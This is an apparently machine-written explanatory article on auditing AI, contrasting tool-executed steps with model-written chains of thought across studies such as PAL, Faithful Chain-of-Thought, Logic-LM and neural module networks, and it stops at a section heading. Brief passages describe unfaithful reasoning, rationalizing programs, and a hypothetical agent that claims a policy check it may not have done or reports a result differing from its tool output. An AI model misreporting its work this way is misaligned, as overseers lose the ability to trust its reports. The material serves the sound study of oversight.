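# Architectural transparency versus trained self-explanation as routes to auditable AI

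## What is the difference between a step that is executed and a step that is written?

An AI system is auditable when an outsider can check what it did and how it reached its results. Engineers have two broad ways to make a system auditable. In architectural transparency, they build the system so that its intermediate steps are operations that other software runs and records, such as programs, database queries or machine-checked proofs. In trained self-explanation, they train the model to write out its steps or reasons in text, for people or other software to read. Most current AI agents do some of each, and both kinds of evidence often appear in the same transcript, where a reader can easily mistake one for the other.

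Both routes start from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers tune these weights on large amounts of text until the network is good at predicting what comes next. To produce an answer, the network predicts a short chunk of text, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again. Developers don't write rules for tasks such as adding up prices or reading a contract. Whatever procedure the network uses is spread across its weights, and even its developers generally cannot work out the procedure by inspecting them.

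A language model can be prompted to write out steps before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) called such a series of intermediate reasoning steps a chain of thought. The researchers put a few worked examples into the prompt, the text given to the model, and the model imitated their format. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM model set a new record on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Earlier models had written out intermediate computations, mainly for programming tasks, in what *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes as "scratchpads". Developers have since moved from prompting to training, and today's reasoning models learn to produce long chains of thought on their own. Each line is still text that the model predicts. The chain becomes part of the input for everything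 that follows, so it can influence the answer, but it does not necessarily do so.

In a tool call, by contrast, software around the model runs what the model writes. The developer tells the model which tools exist and how to ask for them. When the model writes a request in the right format, such as a search query or a block of Python code, the software runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists search, databases and code interpreters among the common tools. It treats a method called ReAct as the standard control loop, in which the model writes a thought, then an action, and then receives an observation from outside. An AI agent is a model that runs this kind of loop to pursue a goal.

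An executed step is an operation that an interpreter, proof checker or other tool carries out, so its result exists regardless of the text the model generates about it. A written step is model-generated text that reads like such an operation.

An audit checks what a system did against a standard, such as the user's instructions or a law. The overseer who makes the check may be a person, an organisation or an automated monitor. Official guidance has begun to separate records of executed steps from written reasoning. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which came out of an international exchange on AI safety, includes a companion report on agents with a table that pairs hazards with remedies. Under "auditability", the table lists tamper-evident logs of an agent's actions, with the parameters and output of each tool call. It lists chain-of-thought monitoring separately, under "legibility",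 as a remedy for opaque reasoning. The two categories overlap somewhat, since the legibility row also includes diagnostics that use recorded traces.

### One problem, worked both ways

In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) cite an example from the GSM8K outputs of Wei and colleagues. In the word problem, John plans to sell all his toys and spend the money on video games. He has 13 lego sets, which sell for $15 each. He buys 8 games at $20 each and has $5 left. How many lego sets does he still have?

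The solution works backwards from the money. The games cost $160 and John had $5 left, so he must have raised $165. At $15 a set, he sold 11, which leaves 2.

The model's text instead multiplies 13 by $15 to get $195, as though every set had been sold. It calculates that the games cost $160, then adds the leftover $5 to the $195 to get $200 as John's total. The next sentence gives the answer as 0, which no line of the chain mentions or derives. The 0 may come from the start of the problem, which describes a plan to sell everything, since a person who sells everything has nothing left. This guess also fits the $195, but the text neither confirms it nor rules it out.

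Alternatively, the model can write a program and leave the answer to a Python interpreter, which is roughly what Lyu and colleagues' own method does. An illustrative program in their format, though not one from their paper, could look like this:

```python
# 1. How much did the games cost? (support: "8 videogames for $20 each")
games_cost = 8 * 20
# 2. How much money did John raise? (depends on 1, support: "has $5 left")
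money_raised = games_cost + 5
# 3. How many lego sets did he sell? (depends on 2)
sets_sold = money_raised / 15
# 4. How many lego sets does he still have? (depends on 3)
answer = 13 - sets_sold
```

The interpreter computes that (160 + 5) / 15 = 11 sets were sold and 2 are left. It skips the lines that begin with #, which are comments for human readers. These comments are written steps inside an executed program, and in their main experiments Lyu and colleagues did nothing to force the comments to match the code.

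Many chains of thought solve problems like this correctly, and the program above works only because the model translated the problem into code correctly. Had the model carried its mistaken total of $200 into the code, the interpreter would have divided 200 by 15, subtracted the result from 13, and returned minus one third as the number of lego sets John owns, with no error message. Running the code does not prevent silent errors of this kind.

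### Faithfulness and plausibility

The program's steps have a fixed relation to its answer, which the prose lacks. The usual vocabulary for this comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and mistakes it for the model's actual reasoning.

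The lego chain is fairly plausible up to its last line, since its sentences are orderly and its calculations are correct. The visible gap between $200 and 0 reveals that the answer doesn't follow from the reasoning, but most cases have no such obvious sign. Lyu and colleagues warn that a chain that agrees with its answer isn't necessarily faithful, because nobody knows how the model actually produced the answer. If the text had ended with 2 sets left and an answer of 2, it would have been more convincing, but its faithfulness would still be unproven.

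Faithfulness is also distinct from correctness. The program that returns minus one third of a lego set gives a wrong answer, but it faithfully shows how that answer was computed, so an overseer can find the bad line.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot measure faithfulness by reading and rating explanations, because anyone able to judge that way would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words behind each of its decisions. Instead, it highlights random meaningful words when the decision is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the highlights of meaningful words and would do better at their task, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system decided. An explanation can therefore be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt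 that any explanation will ever be strictly faithful, and propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Lyu (2024) also defines it that way in *Faithful and Useful Explanations by Large Language Models*.

### The older dispute

The argument predates chatbots and used to concern models that score loan applicants or defendants. A common remedy for an opaque model was to fit a second, simpler model to its outputs and present that as the explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argued that people should instead use models they can read. If an explanation had perfect fidelity, it would be the original model, and nobody would need the original. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its user cannot tell where. It may also match the outputs while relying on different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a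 proprietary tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a model that used race and claimed that COMPAS depended on race too, but COMPAS may have used only age, criminal history and other factors that correlate with race. Rudin also denied that COMPAS's opacity made it more accurate. It needs more than 130 factors, and a three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicted re-arrest equally well.

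The main reply is that a simplification can explain something without being true in every detail. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, observes that natural scientists often distort their models on purpose, and that science has not historically required strict fidelity to the truth. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, defends after-the-fact explanations on similar grounds, provided that researchers test what the explanations suggest. But Oh limits the defence to scientific uses and excludes generative models. That restriction matters because a biologist with a doubtful explanation of a model can run an experiment on the cells, whereas an auditor who wants to know why a system turned down a particular claim has nothing outside the system to test, since the question is about the system's own process.

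Rudin's proposal cannot be applied to a whole language model, however. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, accept that simple models are commendable where people can build them, but point out that this is hard for text and images. They want institutions to justify decisions instead of explaining them. Developers can still apply part of Rudin's proposal by moving individual steps out of the model and into an interpreter.

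Jacovi and Goldberg warned Rudin that "inherently interpretable" is a claim somebody has to verify, and their warning also applies to executed steps. Researchers had regarded attention, the mechanism by which a network weighs parts of its input, as inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on that. A developer's assurance that an agent is transparent by design deserves the same suspicion. Written steps do not fit the old dispute exactly either, because Rudin criticized the use of a second model to explain the first one afterwards, whereas a chain of thought comes from the same model and precedes the answer. Her argument that explanations must be wrong therefore does not settle whether a chain of thought is faithful, which has to be tested by experiment.

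### Five questions about any step

An overseer can ask the same five things about every step, whichever kind it is:

1. Did it happen?
2. Was it carried out correctly?
3. Did the answer depend on it?
4. Was it the right step for the task?
5. Why was it chosen?

A step is easiest to confirm when a tool executed it. If an interpreter multiplies 8 by 20, the software around the model can log the call with its inputs and output. The overseer still has to trust the log, which is why there is demand for tamper-evident logs. A written step such as "13 * $15 = $195" shows only that the model produced those characters. The network may have done something like multiplication or reproduced a familiar product, and the line would look the same either way. This hardly matters for arithmetic, but it matters a good deal when the model writes "I ran the tests and they passed".

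The correctness of a written step can be easy to check. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 13 times 15 is 195. But an interpreter follows fixed rules, so an overseer can rerun the whole program and expect the same result. Prose has to be checked line by line, and many lines, such as a remark that a contract is probably unenforceable, can't be checked by calculation.

The biggest difference is whether the answer depends on the steps before it. In the program, `answer` is computed from `sets_sold`, which is computed from the money raised, so changing the number of games from 8 to 5 changes the result from 2 to 6. The written chain has no such link. Lyu and colleagues point out that a user could correct the text by hand, let the model produce a new answer, and still get a wrong one. But the program guarantees this dependence only if the interpreter's output is the final answer. In an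 agent, the result of a tool call usually goes back to the model, which then writes the final reply. An auditor can use a log to confirm that a search ran and what it returned, but not that the model used the result.

Execution gives almost no help in judging whether a step suits the task. If the task doesn't call for adding $5 to $195, the sum is useless even when it is correct, whether a model writes it or Python computes it. To catch the error, the overseer has to compare the step with the user's request. The comments and the chain of thought may be the most useful aid, because the overseer can read there, in plain words, what each step is for. The weak point is the model's translation of an ordinary request into code or a tool call, and Lyu and colleagues concede that this stage of their own system is still opaque.

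An interpreter's log would show that the program divided by 15, but not why the model wrote that line. The easiest explanation to obtain is the model's own, which is another written step and may be plausible without being faithful.

### Most systems contain both

The loop that Hu and colleagues describe mixes executed and written steps by design, so the contrast applies to steps more than to whole products. An imaginary refund agent, for example, writes that the customer seems to be within the 30-day limit, then queries the order database and gets a purchase date. It writes that the purchase was 28 days ago, sends the refund through the payment system, and tells the customer that it has checked the shop's policy. The query and the payment are in the execution record. The count of 28 days is a written step that anyone can verify from the recorded date. The only evidence for the policy check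 is the agent's own sentence, so the check may never have happened. Calling the whole agent transparent or opaque would hide these differences in evidence.

An executed step and a written one can contain exactly the same code. A model can write a program and then, without running it, write what it predicts the program would return. When Lyu and colleagues tried this as a control, accuracy on GSM8K fell steeply. To tell whether the code was run, an overseer needs a record from the software that was supposed to run it.

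## What does running a program guarantee about an answer?

An overseer who has such a record and can confirm that the code ran knows how the program produced its output, but not how the model got from the question to that program. How much this helps an audit therefore depends on how much of the problem is solved by running the program rather than by writing it, and on whether the answer the user receives is the program's output.

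### Letting Python do the arithmetic

In November 2022 two groups published nearly the same method. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) adapted chain-of-thought prompting, where each worked example in the prompt consists of a question, a written solution and an answer. They rewrote the solutions as Python code and deleted the answers. Given a new question, the model follows the pattern and writes a program. Ordinary software then runs the program in a Python interpreter, and the result is the answer. One of their prompt examples is about Olivia, who has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The code sets `money_initial = 23`, `bagels = 5` and `bagel_cost = 3`, multiplies the last two and subtracts the result from the first. The answer, 8, does not appear anywhere in the example.

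With Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, this method solved 72.0% of the GSM8K word problems, against 65.6% for chains of thought from the same model. Gao and colleagues then made the arithmetic harder by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Chains of thought fell to 23.1%, while programs still solved 61.2%. In 16 of the 25 cases they inspected, the written reasoning was nearly identical for the small and the large numbers, so the model had still planned the solution correctly but made mistakes in the arithmetic.

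Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, also gave the programs access to SymPy, a Python library for algebra, so the model could write an equation and use the library to solve it. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports with figures often in the millions, accuracy rose from 40.4% with chains of thought to 64.5% with programs.

Chen and colleagues examined 198 answers marked wrong on the financial dataset TAT-QA. The program had the wrong values in 47% of them, the wrong logic in 33%, and both in 15%. They judged the remaining 5% to be correct after all. They traced none of the errors to the interpreter; all of them occurred when the model turned the question into code.

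Variable names also mattered, even though Python attaches no meaning to them. When Chen and colleagues replaced descriptive names with `a`, `b` and `c`, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.6% to 60.2%, presumably because descriptive names help the model keep track of which quantity is which as it writes. But an overseer can treat the names only as labels, because running the program doesn't check that they describe their values. The lego program would have returned the same 2 if the model had given the cost of the games an unrelated name.

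### The guarantee, stated exactly

Write Q for the question, C for the chain of steps and A for the answer. The two methods then look like this:

```
chain of thought:   C ~ p(C | Q)    A ~ p(A | Q, C)
program:            C ~ p(C | Q)    A = run(C)
```

The sign ~ means that the model draws the text on the left from a probability distribution. In a chain of thought, the model draws the answer from p(A | Q, C), the distribution over answers given the question Q and the chain C. Because the question is still in its input, the model can get the answer from Q in a way that C doesn't show. The answer may well depend on the chain for many questions, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

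When C is a program, an interpreter computes the answer A, so there is no second random draw. Once C is fixed, the interpreter returns the same A whatever the question Q was, so the question can affect the answer only by affecting the program. This means A is independent of Q given C, or p(A | Q, C) = p(A | C), with all of the probability on run(C).

This property lets an overseer rerun the lego program, or change one of its lines and attribute any difference in the output to that line.

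The guarantee holds only if the interpreter works properly and the program doesn't use anything that changes between runs, such as the clock, a random number or a web page. C must also include only the code, not the comments that split the question into subquestions in Lyu and colleagues' method, Faithful Chain-of-Thought. In a side experiment on five sets of math problems, the researchers required the comments to form a consistent plan and the code to use exactly the quantities that the comments named. Accuracy fell on all five sets, by as much as 5.9 points, so some of the programs that had produced right answers evidently didn't match their comments.

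### Would a pear sink in water?

Lyu and colleagues took the idea beyond arithmetic. For questions of general knowledge, their model writes Datalog, a language in which a programmer states facts and rules and an engine derives what follows from them. One of their examples is the question "Would a pear sink in water?" Without its comments and declarations, the program comes down to three lines:

```
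Has_density("pear", 0.6).
Has_density("water", 1).
Answer() :- Has_density("pear", d1), Has_density("water", d2), d1 > d2.
```

The first two lines give densities in grams per cubic centimetre. The third is a rule that makes the answer yes if the pear's density is greater than the water's. Since 0.6 is not greater than 1, the engine cannot derive a yes, so the answer is no.

The engine only compared two numbers. It has no information about fruit. Both densities come from the translation stage, as does the principle that an object sinks if it is denser than water, which the question doesn't mention. This program is a worked example in the prompt, so a person could have checked it. When the model follows the pattern on a new question, it supplies the facts from memory. If the program had given the pear's density as 1.1, the engine would have returned yes, and the guarantee would still have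 held.

In the lego program, by contrast, every number comes from the question, so an overseer can check the values against the question. The overseer needs a reference book to check the 0.6, but the program containing it at least isolates the figure to look up.

Lyu and colleagues collected several failures of this type. In one, the model was asked whether the largest city in New Mexico is also known as Yootó. It correctly identified the city as Albuquerque, but then stated that Albuquerque is also known as Yootó, which is a name for Santa Fe. In another, the model correctly wrote in a comment that *The Lucy Show* and *JAG* are different television series. The Datalog line below it declared them to be the same one, so someone who checked only the comments would have approved the program.

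### Ten datasets and one clear loss

Lyu and colleagues tested Faithful Chain-of-Thought with Codex on ten datasets. The model wrote Python for mathematics, dates and sports, and Datalog for general knowledge. For a kitchen robot it wrote a goal in PDDL, a language for planning problems, and planning software worked out the actions. For family relationships it wrote statements such as "Vincent is Dorothy's son", and a small engine combined them with rules such as "a daughter's son is a grandson". These are the percentages of correct answers when the model gave one answer per question:

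| Dataset | Task | Chain of thought | Faithful Chain-of-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school math | 63.3 | 72.3 |
| SVAMP | Short math problems | 77.3 | 83.4 |
| MultiArith | Short math problems | 96.5 | 98.8 |
| ASDiv | Short math problems | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| AQuA | Multiple-choice algebra | 42.1 | 47.2 |
| SayCan | Plans for a kitchen robot | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no general knowledge | 72.5 | 63.0 |
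| Date Understanding | Working out dates | 59.9 | 81.6 |
| Sports Understanding | Is a sports sentence plausible? | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| CLUTRR | Family relationships | 48.5 | 58.9 |

Programs scored higher than chain of thought on nine of the ten datasets, though the margins on ASDiv and Sports Understanding were too small to be meaningful. These figures come from the later version of the paper. In the February 2023 preprint, Lyu and colleagues reported 73.2% for chain of thought on StrategyQA and 40.8% on CLUTRR. Their own method scored the same on those two datasets in both versions, but the baseline improved on CLUTRR, so the gain there, the largest in the preprint's summary, shrank from 18.1 points to 10.4.

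To understand the loss on StrategyQA, Lyu and colleagues examined 70 questions that chain of thought had answered correctly and their method had not. In 29% the model had written invalid Datalog. In another 24% it had produced an endless series of subquestions. Asked whether potatoes are native to Europe, it went from the Andes to South America, the Western Hemisphere, the Earth and finally the "Omniverse". Other failures involved irrelevant subquestions (17%), false facts (10%) and bad reasoning from true facts (10%). They mainly blame the scarcity of Datalog in Codex's training data, which better training could fix. They also suggest that many StrategyQA questions are hard because of the facts they require, not the reasoning. Writing better Datalog wouldn't supply those facts, and the engine only works with the facts it receives.

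In the study, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 50.8 points, from 72.3% to 21.5%, when the model had to predict the result of its program without the solver. Gao and colleagues had found almost the same drop, from 72.0% to 23.2%. The drop measures how badly Codex predicted the output of code, rather than the advantage of programs over prose. That advantage was 9 points, since ordinary chains of thought, in which the model writes down intermediate results as it goes, reached 63.3% on the same problems. On the robot plans, where each part of the goal corresponds closely to an action, removing the solver did not lower accuracy.

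Lyu and colleagues also classified 100 of the errors that their full method made on GSM8K. They had picked the sample for variety, so the shares are only a rough guide to how common each error is:

- a wrong subquestion (49)
- code that failed to answer a correct subquestion (24)
- a misreading of the problem's wording (12)
- output that stopped midway, usually because the model had begun to repeat itself (7)
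- a mistake in the dataset's own answer (5)
- a missing subquestion (3)

The misreadings are the hardest to catch. In one problem, Martin will lose 1.25 pounds a week if he eats Cheerios for breakfast and gain 1.75 pounds a week if he eats donuts. The task is to find the difference in his weight after five weeks. The model's program had sensible variable names and ran without errors, but it multiplied both figures by five and subtracted one from the other, which gives 2.5 pounds. It should have added them, because one is a loss and the other a gain, for a difference of 15 pounds.

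The researchers think the wrong subquestions are easier to deal with, because a user who can't program could still read the plain-language plan and delete or rewrite the bad line. That's plausible, but they left the idea for future work and didn't test it with users.

An answer can also be right when the program is wrong. Lyu and colleagues asked people, mostly paid raters who could code, to judge the reasoning in programs that had led to correct answers. The raters found 92% of the math programs entirely correct, but only 66.7% of those for StrategyQA. One question was whether Karachi had been part of Alexander the Great's success. The program correctly answered "true", but it relied on the false claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. With only two possible answers, bad reasoning will often reach the right one. The program is still a faithful account of how the system got its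 answer.

All the GSM8K errors in the sample arose in translation, apart from five that were mistakes in the dataset's own answers. Lyu and colleagues admit that this stage is still opaque. They can show how the code about Martin's breakfasts produced 2.5, but not why the model wrote a minus sign. Few researchers could rerun the experiments to find out, because OpenAI withdrew that version of Codex in March 2023.

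Some of the method's best scores came from a different procedure, in which the model wrote 40 programs for each question and the system took the most common result. This raised accuracy on GSM8K to 80.0%. The answer then depends on a vote as well as a program, and an overseer who sees only one of the winning programs won't know whether 39 of the 40 programs gave that answer or only 15 did, with 14 giving another.

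### Describing the problem and leaving the reasoning to a solver

A Python program lists operations in the order the computer should perform them. That suits arithmetic, but many logic puzzles require the solver to try out cases and eliminate them. *LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) therefore had the model only translate the problem into a set of formulas, and left the search for an answer to one of four solvers. For a puzzle about five books on a shelf, the model writes formulas that give each book a position from 1 to 5 and require the blue book's number to be higher than the yellow book's. A constraint solver then looks for an arrangement that satisfies them.

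In one of their examples, a woman called Karen binge-watches every popular Netflix show and downloads exactly the Netflix shows she binge-watches. She hasn't downloaded *Black Mirror*, which is a Netflix show, and the question is whether it is popular. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, converted each sentence into a formula of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". The formulas imply that Karen doesn't binge-watch *Black Mirror*, since she would otherwise have downloaded it, and hence that it isn't popular. The model had to get the formulas right but didn't have to find this argument itself.

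Pan and colleagues write that the reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct", which conflates faithfulness with truth. The solver's conclusion follows from the formulas even if they misstate the problem, so the guarantee about A and C doesn't depend on a correct formulation. The formulation must be correct only for the conclusion to be a true answer to the original question. Gao and colleagues apply the condition correctly, promising an accurate answer if the program is correct.

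The guarantee also covered fewer answers than the system's description suggests. If the formulas contain a grammatical error, the solver returns nothing, and Logic-LM falls back on an ordinary chain of thought. Pan and colleagues tested it on five datasets, the hardest of which consists of analytical puzzles from the American law school admission test. Only 32.6% of GPT-4's formulations ran on that dataset, so about two-thirds of the answers in Logic-LM's score came from chains of thought. A user who knew only that the system "uses a symbolic solver" would have been wrong about how it produced most of those answers. The execution record would have to include the route the system took for each answer.

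Even the formulations that ran gave the right answer only 60% of the time. In one ordering puzzle, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and wrote a constraint that reversed the order. The solver accepted it because the formula was well-formed.

Pan and colleagues tried to repair bad formulations by sending the solver's error messages back to the model and asking for a new attempt. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, this raised the share of GPT-4's formulations that ran from 79.9% to 85.8%, while accuracy among those that ran went from 80.4% to 79.9%. Error messages help fix grammatical errors, such as an undefined variable, but the solver has no access to the puzzle's meaning, so it cannot detect that Dan should be below Eve.

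### A program that only prints the answer

A program can also satisfy the formal guarantee without calculating anything. For the lego problem, the single line `answer = 2` is valid Python, and running it returns 2, so A = run(C) holds. The formula requires that the question affect the answer only through the program, but it doesn't limit how much the model works out before writing the program.

Chen and colleagues ran into a mild version of this. When they gave the model instructions but no worked examples, it sometimes put its reasoning into comments instead of code. They made the model less likely to produce the character #, and accuracy improved greatly.

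Most programs lie between the lego program and a printed answer. One of Gao and colleagues' examples lists a chair, two potatoes, a cauliflower, a lettuce, two tables, a cabbage, two onions and three fridges, and asks how many vegetables there are. The program contains a table of the vegetables with their quantities, and Python adds them up to get 7. The model has already separated the vegetables from the other items before the code runs. Python does even less in an example from Lyu and colleagues. To decide whether "Sam Darnold passed the puck" is a plausible sentence, the program sets the player's sport to "football" and the sport of the phrase to "hockey", then checks whether the two words match. The model supplied both sports from its own knowledge, and Python only compared them.

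A more serious worry is that a program, like prose, can be a rationalization. A model might settle on an answer first and then write a program that produces it. If something in its training inclined it to answer that pears sink, it could write 1.1 for the density, and running the program would confirm that answer. Rerunning the program would not expose this, because the formula concerns only what happens after C exists.

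How much room there is for this depends on where the program's constants come from. An overseer can compare a number copied from the question with the question, and can recompute a number that the program computes. If a number comes from neither, the model supplied it, and an overseer should check it first. The lego program has no such numbers, but both densities in the pear program came from the model.

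Even so, it is easier to tell when a program did no work. Anyone who opens a file and finds only `answer = 2` can see that the program calculated nothing, whereas a chain of thought that played no part in producing the answer can look exactly like one that did.

### When the model writes the final answer

Everything above assumes a single pass, where the model writes one program, software runs it, and the output is the answer. Gao and colleagues mention that one could also run the code piece by piece and return each result to the model before it writes the next piece. They chose the single run for simplicity. Today's agents generally work the other way:

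```
C1 ~ p(C1 | Q)                     R1 = run(C1)
C2 ~ p(C2 | Q, C1, R1)             R2 = run(C2)
...
A  ~ p(A | Q, C1, R1, ..., Cn, Rn)
```

Each result R still comes from running the matching program or tool call C. But the last line has the same form as a chain of thought. The model writes the answer with the question, the programs and the results all in its input, and the answer may or may not depend on the results. Even if every executed step is correct, nothing in the loop prevents the agent from telling the user that John has 3 lego sets left when the interpreter returned 2.

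The early systems already had small gaps of this sort. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a program calculates that two trains will meet 2.05 hours after 11 a.m. The question is multiple-choice and the options are clock times, so the model works out the final answer in prose from the program's output. On AQuA, Lyu and colleagues gave the program's result back to the model and asked which option was closest. Strictly speaking, their guarantee on that dataset covers the numerical result but not the letter the system chose. In Logic-LM, a constraint solver may return a list that puts a convertible first, a tractor second and a minivan third, and either a fixed rule or a language model turns this into "the convertible is the oldest".

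These last steps are short enough for an overseer to check at a glance. For example, 2.05 hours after 11 a.m. is 1:03 p.m. But an agent may instead compress the results of forty tool calls into one paragraph. Checking that paragraph against the results takes a lot of work, and a sentence such as "the documents raise no concerns" may not correspond to any single result.

Developers accept this because a loop can recover from mistakes. A program that reads the wrong column of a table in a single pass cannot correct the error, whereas an agent can notice an absurd result and try again. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts such feedback among the main benefits of agent systems, but warns that agents often retry repeatedly without any real revision. To keep the ability to recover and still ensure that the reply matches the program's result,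 a developer could have ordinary software copy the crucial result into the reply unchanged and let the model write only the text around it. This works well for a balance or a date, but much less well for a judgment.

Agents also weaken the guarantee for individual calls. A query to a shop's order database, unlike a Python sum, may return something different tomorrow. An overseer can't confirm that R came from C by running the query again, and has to rely on the output that the software recorded at the time. Some calls also change things outside the program, which makes rerunning them a poor way to audit them. Chen and colleagues stopped their programs from importing extra modules because generated code might, for instance, delete a directory.

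### What newer systems do about translation errors

Recent research on solver-based systems has concentrated on translating problems into input a solver can run. In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2025) had the model pick the right solver for each problem as well as write its input. GPT-4o chose the expected solver 98.0% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, did so 99.3% of the time, but writing the input was harder. On FOLIO, GPT-4o scored 69.1% with the solver and 76.0% when it answered the question directly, with a hint about the type of reasoning required. Smaller models did far worse, and invalid formulas caused 60 to 80% of their errors.

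To remedy this, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the small models on formulas that GPT-4o had written. More of the formulas then ran, and the best model's accuracy on a mixture of all the datasets rose from 26.2% to 59.6%, but translation still depended on what a neural network had learned.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning*, assume instead that some translations will be wrong and try to limit the effect of those errors. Their system, SSR, first replaces an obviously malformed formula with a placeholder that is always true, so that the malformed text doesn't crash the solver. If SSR finds more than one such formula, or if the question itself is garbled, it falls back on a chain of thought.

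SSR then checks whether the remaining formulas can all be true together. If they can't, the solver keeps the consistent subset with the largest total weight and drops the rest. Each formula φ has a weight w(φ) = exp(−H(φ)), where H(φ) is the model's average uncertainty over the formula's tokens, calculated from the probabilities it gave them. The weight is near 1 when the model was confident in what it wrote and lower when it was less certain.

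Conversely, the formulas may leave several answers open, often because the problem relies on a fact too obvious to state. The solver then searches for a single missing fact that would determine the answer, and the system asks the model whether the problem or common knowledge supports that fact. This question is much narrower than the original, and an overseer can read it and disagree with the model's reply.

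With GPT-5.4, SSR beat both Logic-LM and plain chains of thought on FOLIO, but only by a few points. With a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, removing the filter cut accuracy on FOLIO from 64.5% to 48.0%. The confidence weights mattered little, and equal weights did just as well on two of the four datasets.

Wang and colleagues also counted how often the small model's answers came from the solver, which Logic-LM's overall scores had obscured. On FOLIO, the solver handled 93 problems and got 80% right, while the fallback handled 106 and got 59% right. Over half of the answers on that dataset therefore had no executed reasoning behind them. The researchers point out that the problems the model failed to translate were probably harder to begin with, so the difference in accuracy doesn't measure the benefit of the solver alone.

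These repairs complicate the record. When SSR discards a formula, the answer still follows from the remaining formulas, but an overseer needs to know which formula was discarded and why. Otherwise, SSR could drop a condition from the user's request without the overseer noticing. When the model confirms a missing fact, the executed argument includes a step that the model wrote.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces translation errors without eliminating them. This is partly because SSR makes repairs only when a formula is malformed, when formulas conflict, or when they leave the answer open. If the model writes that Dan is above Eve when the puzzle places Dan below Eve, the formulas may still be consistent and lead to exactly one answer. The solver will then return that answer without triggering any of the safeguards.

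## What if the steps are themselves calls to neural networks?

A solver needs formal input, which many tasks lack. Nobody can write a formula that finds the dogs in a photograph or decides whether a medical study was well run. For such tasks, a developer can write ordinary code that fixes which parts of a system run, in what order and on what input, and make each part a neural network. The execution record then shows that a part called `find[dogs]` ran and what it returned. But a network doesn't follow fixed rules as an interpreter does, so the part's name only describes what the developer intended it to do. An overseer needs to know whether the part finds dogs before relying on the record.

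### Networks arranged to fit the question

*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) describes a system of this kind that answers questions about pictures. A grammar parser turns each question into a layout of small networks, or modules. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", one module marks the red regions of the image and another marks the circles. A third shifts the circle marks upwards, a fourth keeps the places where the shifted marks overlap the red regions, and a fifth converts the result into yes or no. The modules mostly pass each other heat maps of the image, which a person can look at.

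The layout determines which modules run, but not what each one learns to do. Andreas and colleagues trained all the modules together on final answers and expected them to specialize as a result. They also combined the modules' output with predictions from a separate network that received only the question. This network helped with grammar and with sensible guesses, such as that a bear is brown, but it also meant the system could name the right colour without any module having found the bear.

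Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether modules do the jobs they are named after. In one task, the system had to judge whether a sentence correctly described a pair of photographs. The sentence "All the dogs are black" becomes this program:

```
equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))
```

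The system should count all the dogs, count the black ones and compare the two numbers. In one example it correctly answered "false", although `find[dogs]` had missed a dog. The module had merged finding and filtering into one step.

For 536 examples, experts drew boxes around the objects that each module should have returned. The researchers supplied the correct programs, so parsing mistakes couldn't count against the modules. They scored the modules with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a module returns most of the right objects and few wrong ones. Perfect modules would have scored 0.89, because the software that proposed candidate objects missed some. The basic system's modules scored 0.11. Yet the system judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly, almost as many as a comparable network without modules (71.7%), so readers couldn't have told from its answers that the modules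 were identifying objects poorly.

Much of the trouble came from the counting module. It received the objects' visual features as well as the previous module's selection, so it could find and filter objects itself, and training on final answers then did little to correct the earlier modules. When Subramanian and colleagues replaced the counting module with a plain sum of the probabilities it received, the modules' score rose to 0.28 and accuracy fell to 68.4%.

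Modules also picked up information from other words in the question. In the phrase "red car", the network's representation of "car" may already include "red", so `find[car]` can return only the red cars, leaving nothing for the filter to remove. The best version hid the other words from each module, pretrained the finding and filtering modules on labelled objects, and used a more careful counter. It scored 0.47, with an accuracy of 68.7%.

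A low score can also mean that a module performs its task poorly. Even in the best version, the finding module averaged 0.71 on dogs and 0.05 on safety pins. But poor performance alone doesn't explain how the basic system could correctly count three objects in a picture for which `find` produced meaningless output.

The researchers got better results on DROP, a set of questions about written passages. When they trained some modules on intermediate outputs as well as final answers, the modules' outputs improved and the answers got slightly better too. Adding a module that could answer straight from the passage made the other modules' outputs worse but raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5, so developers who look only at that score would keep the added module.

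### Concept scores that carry extra information

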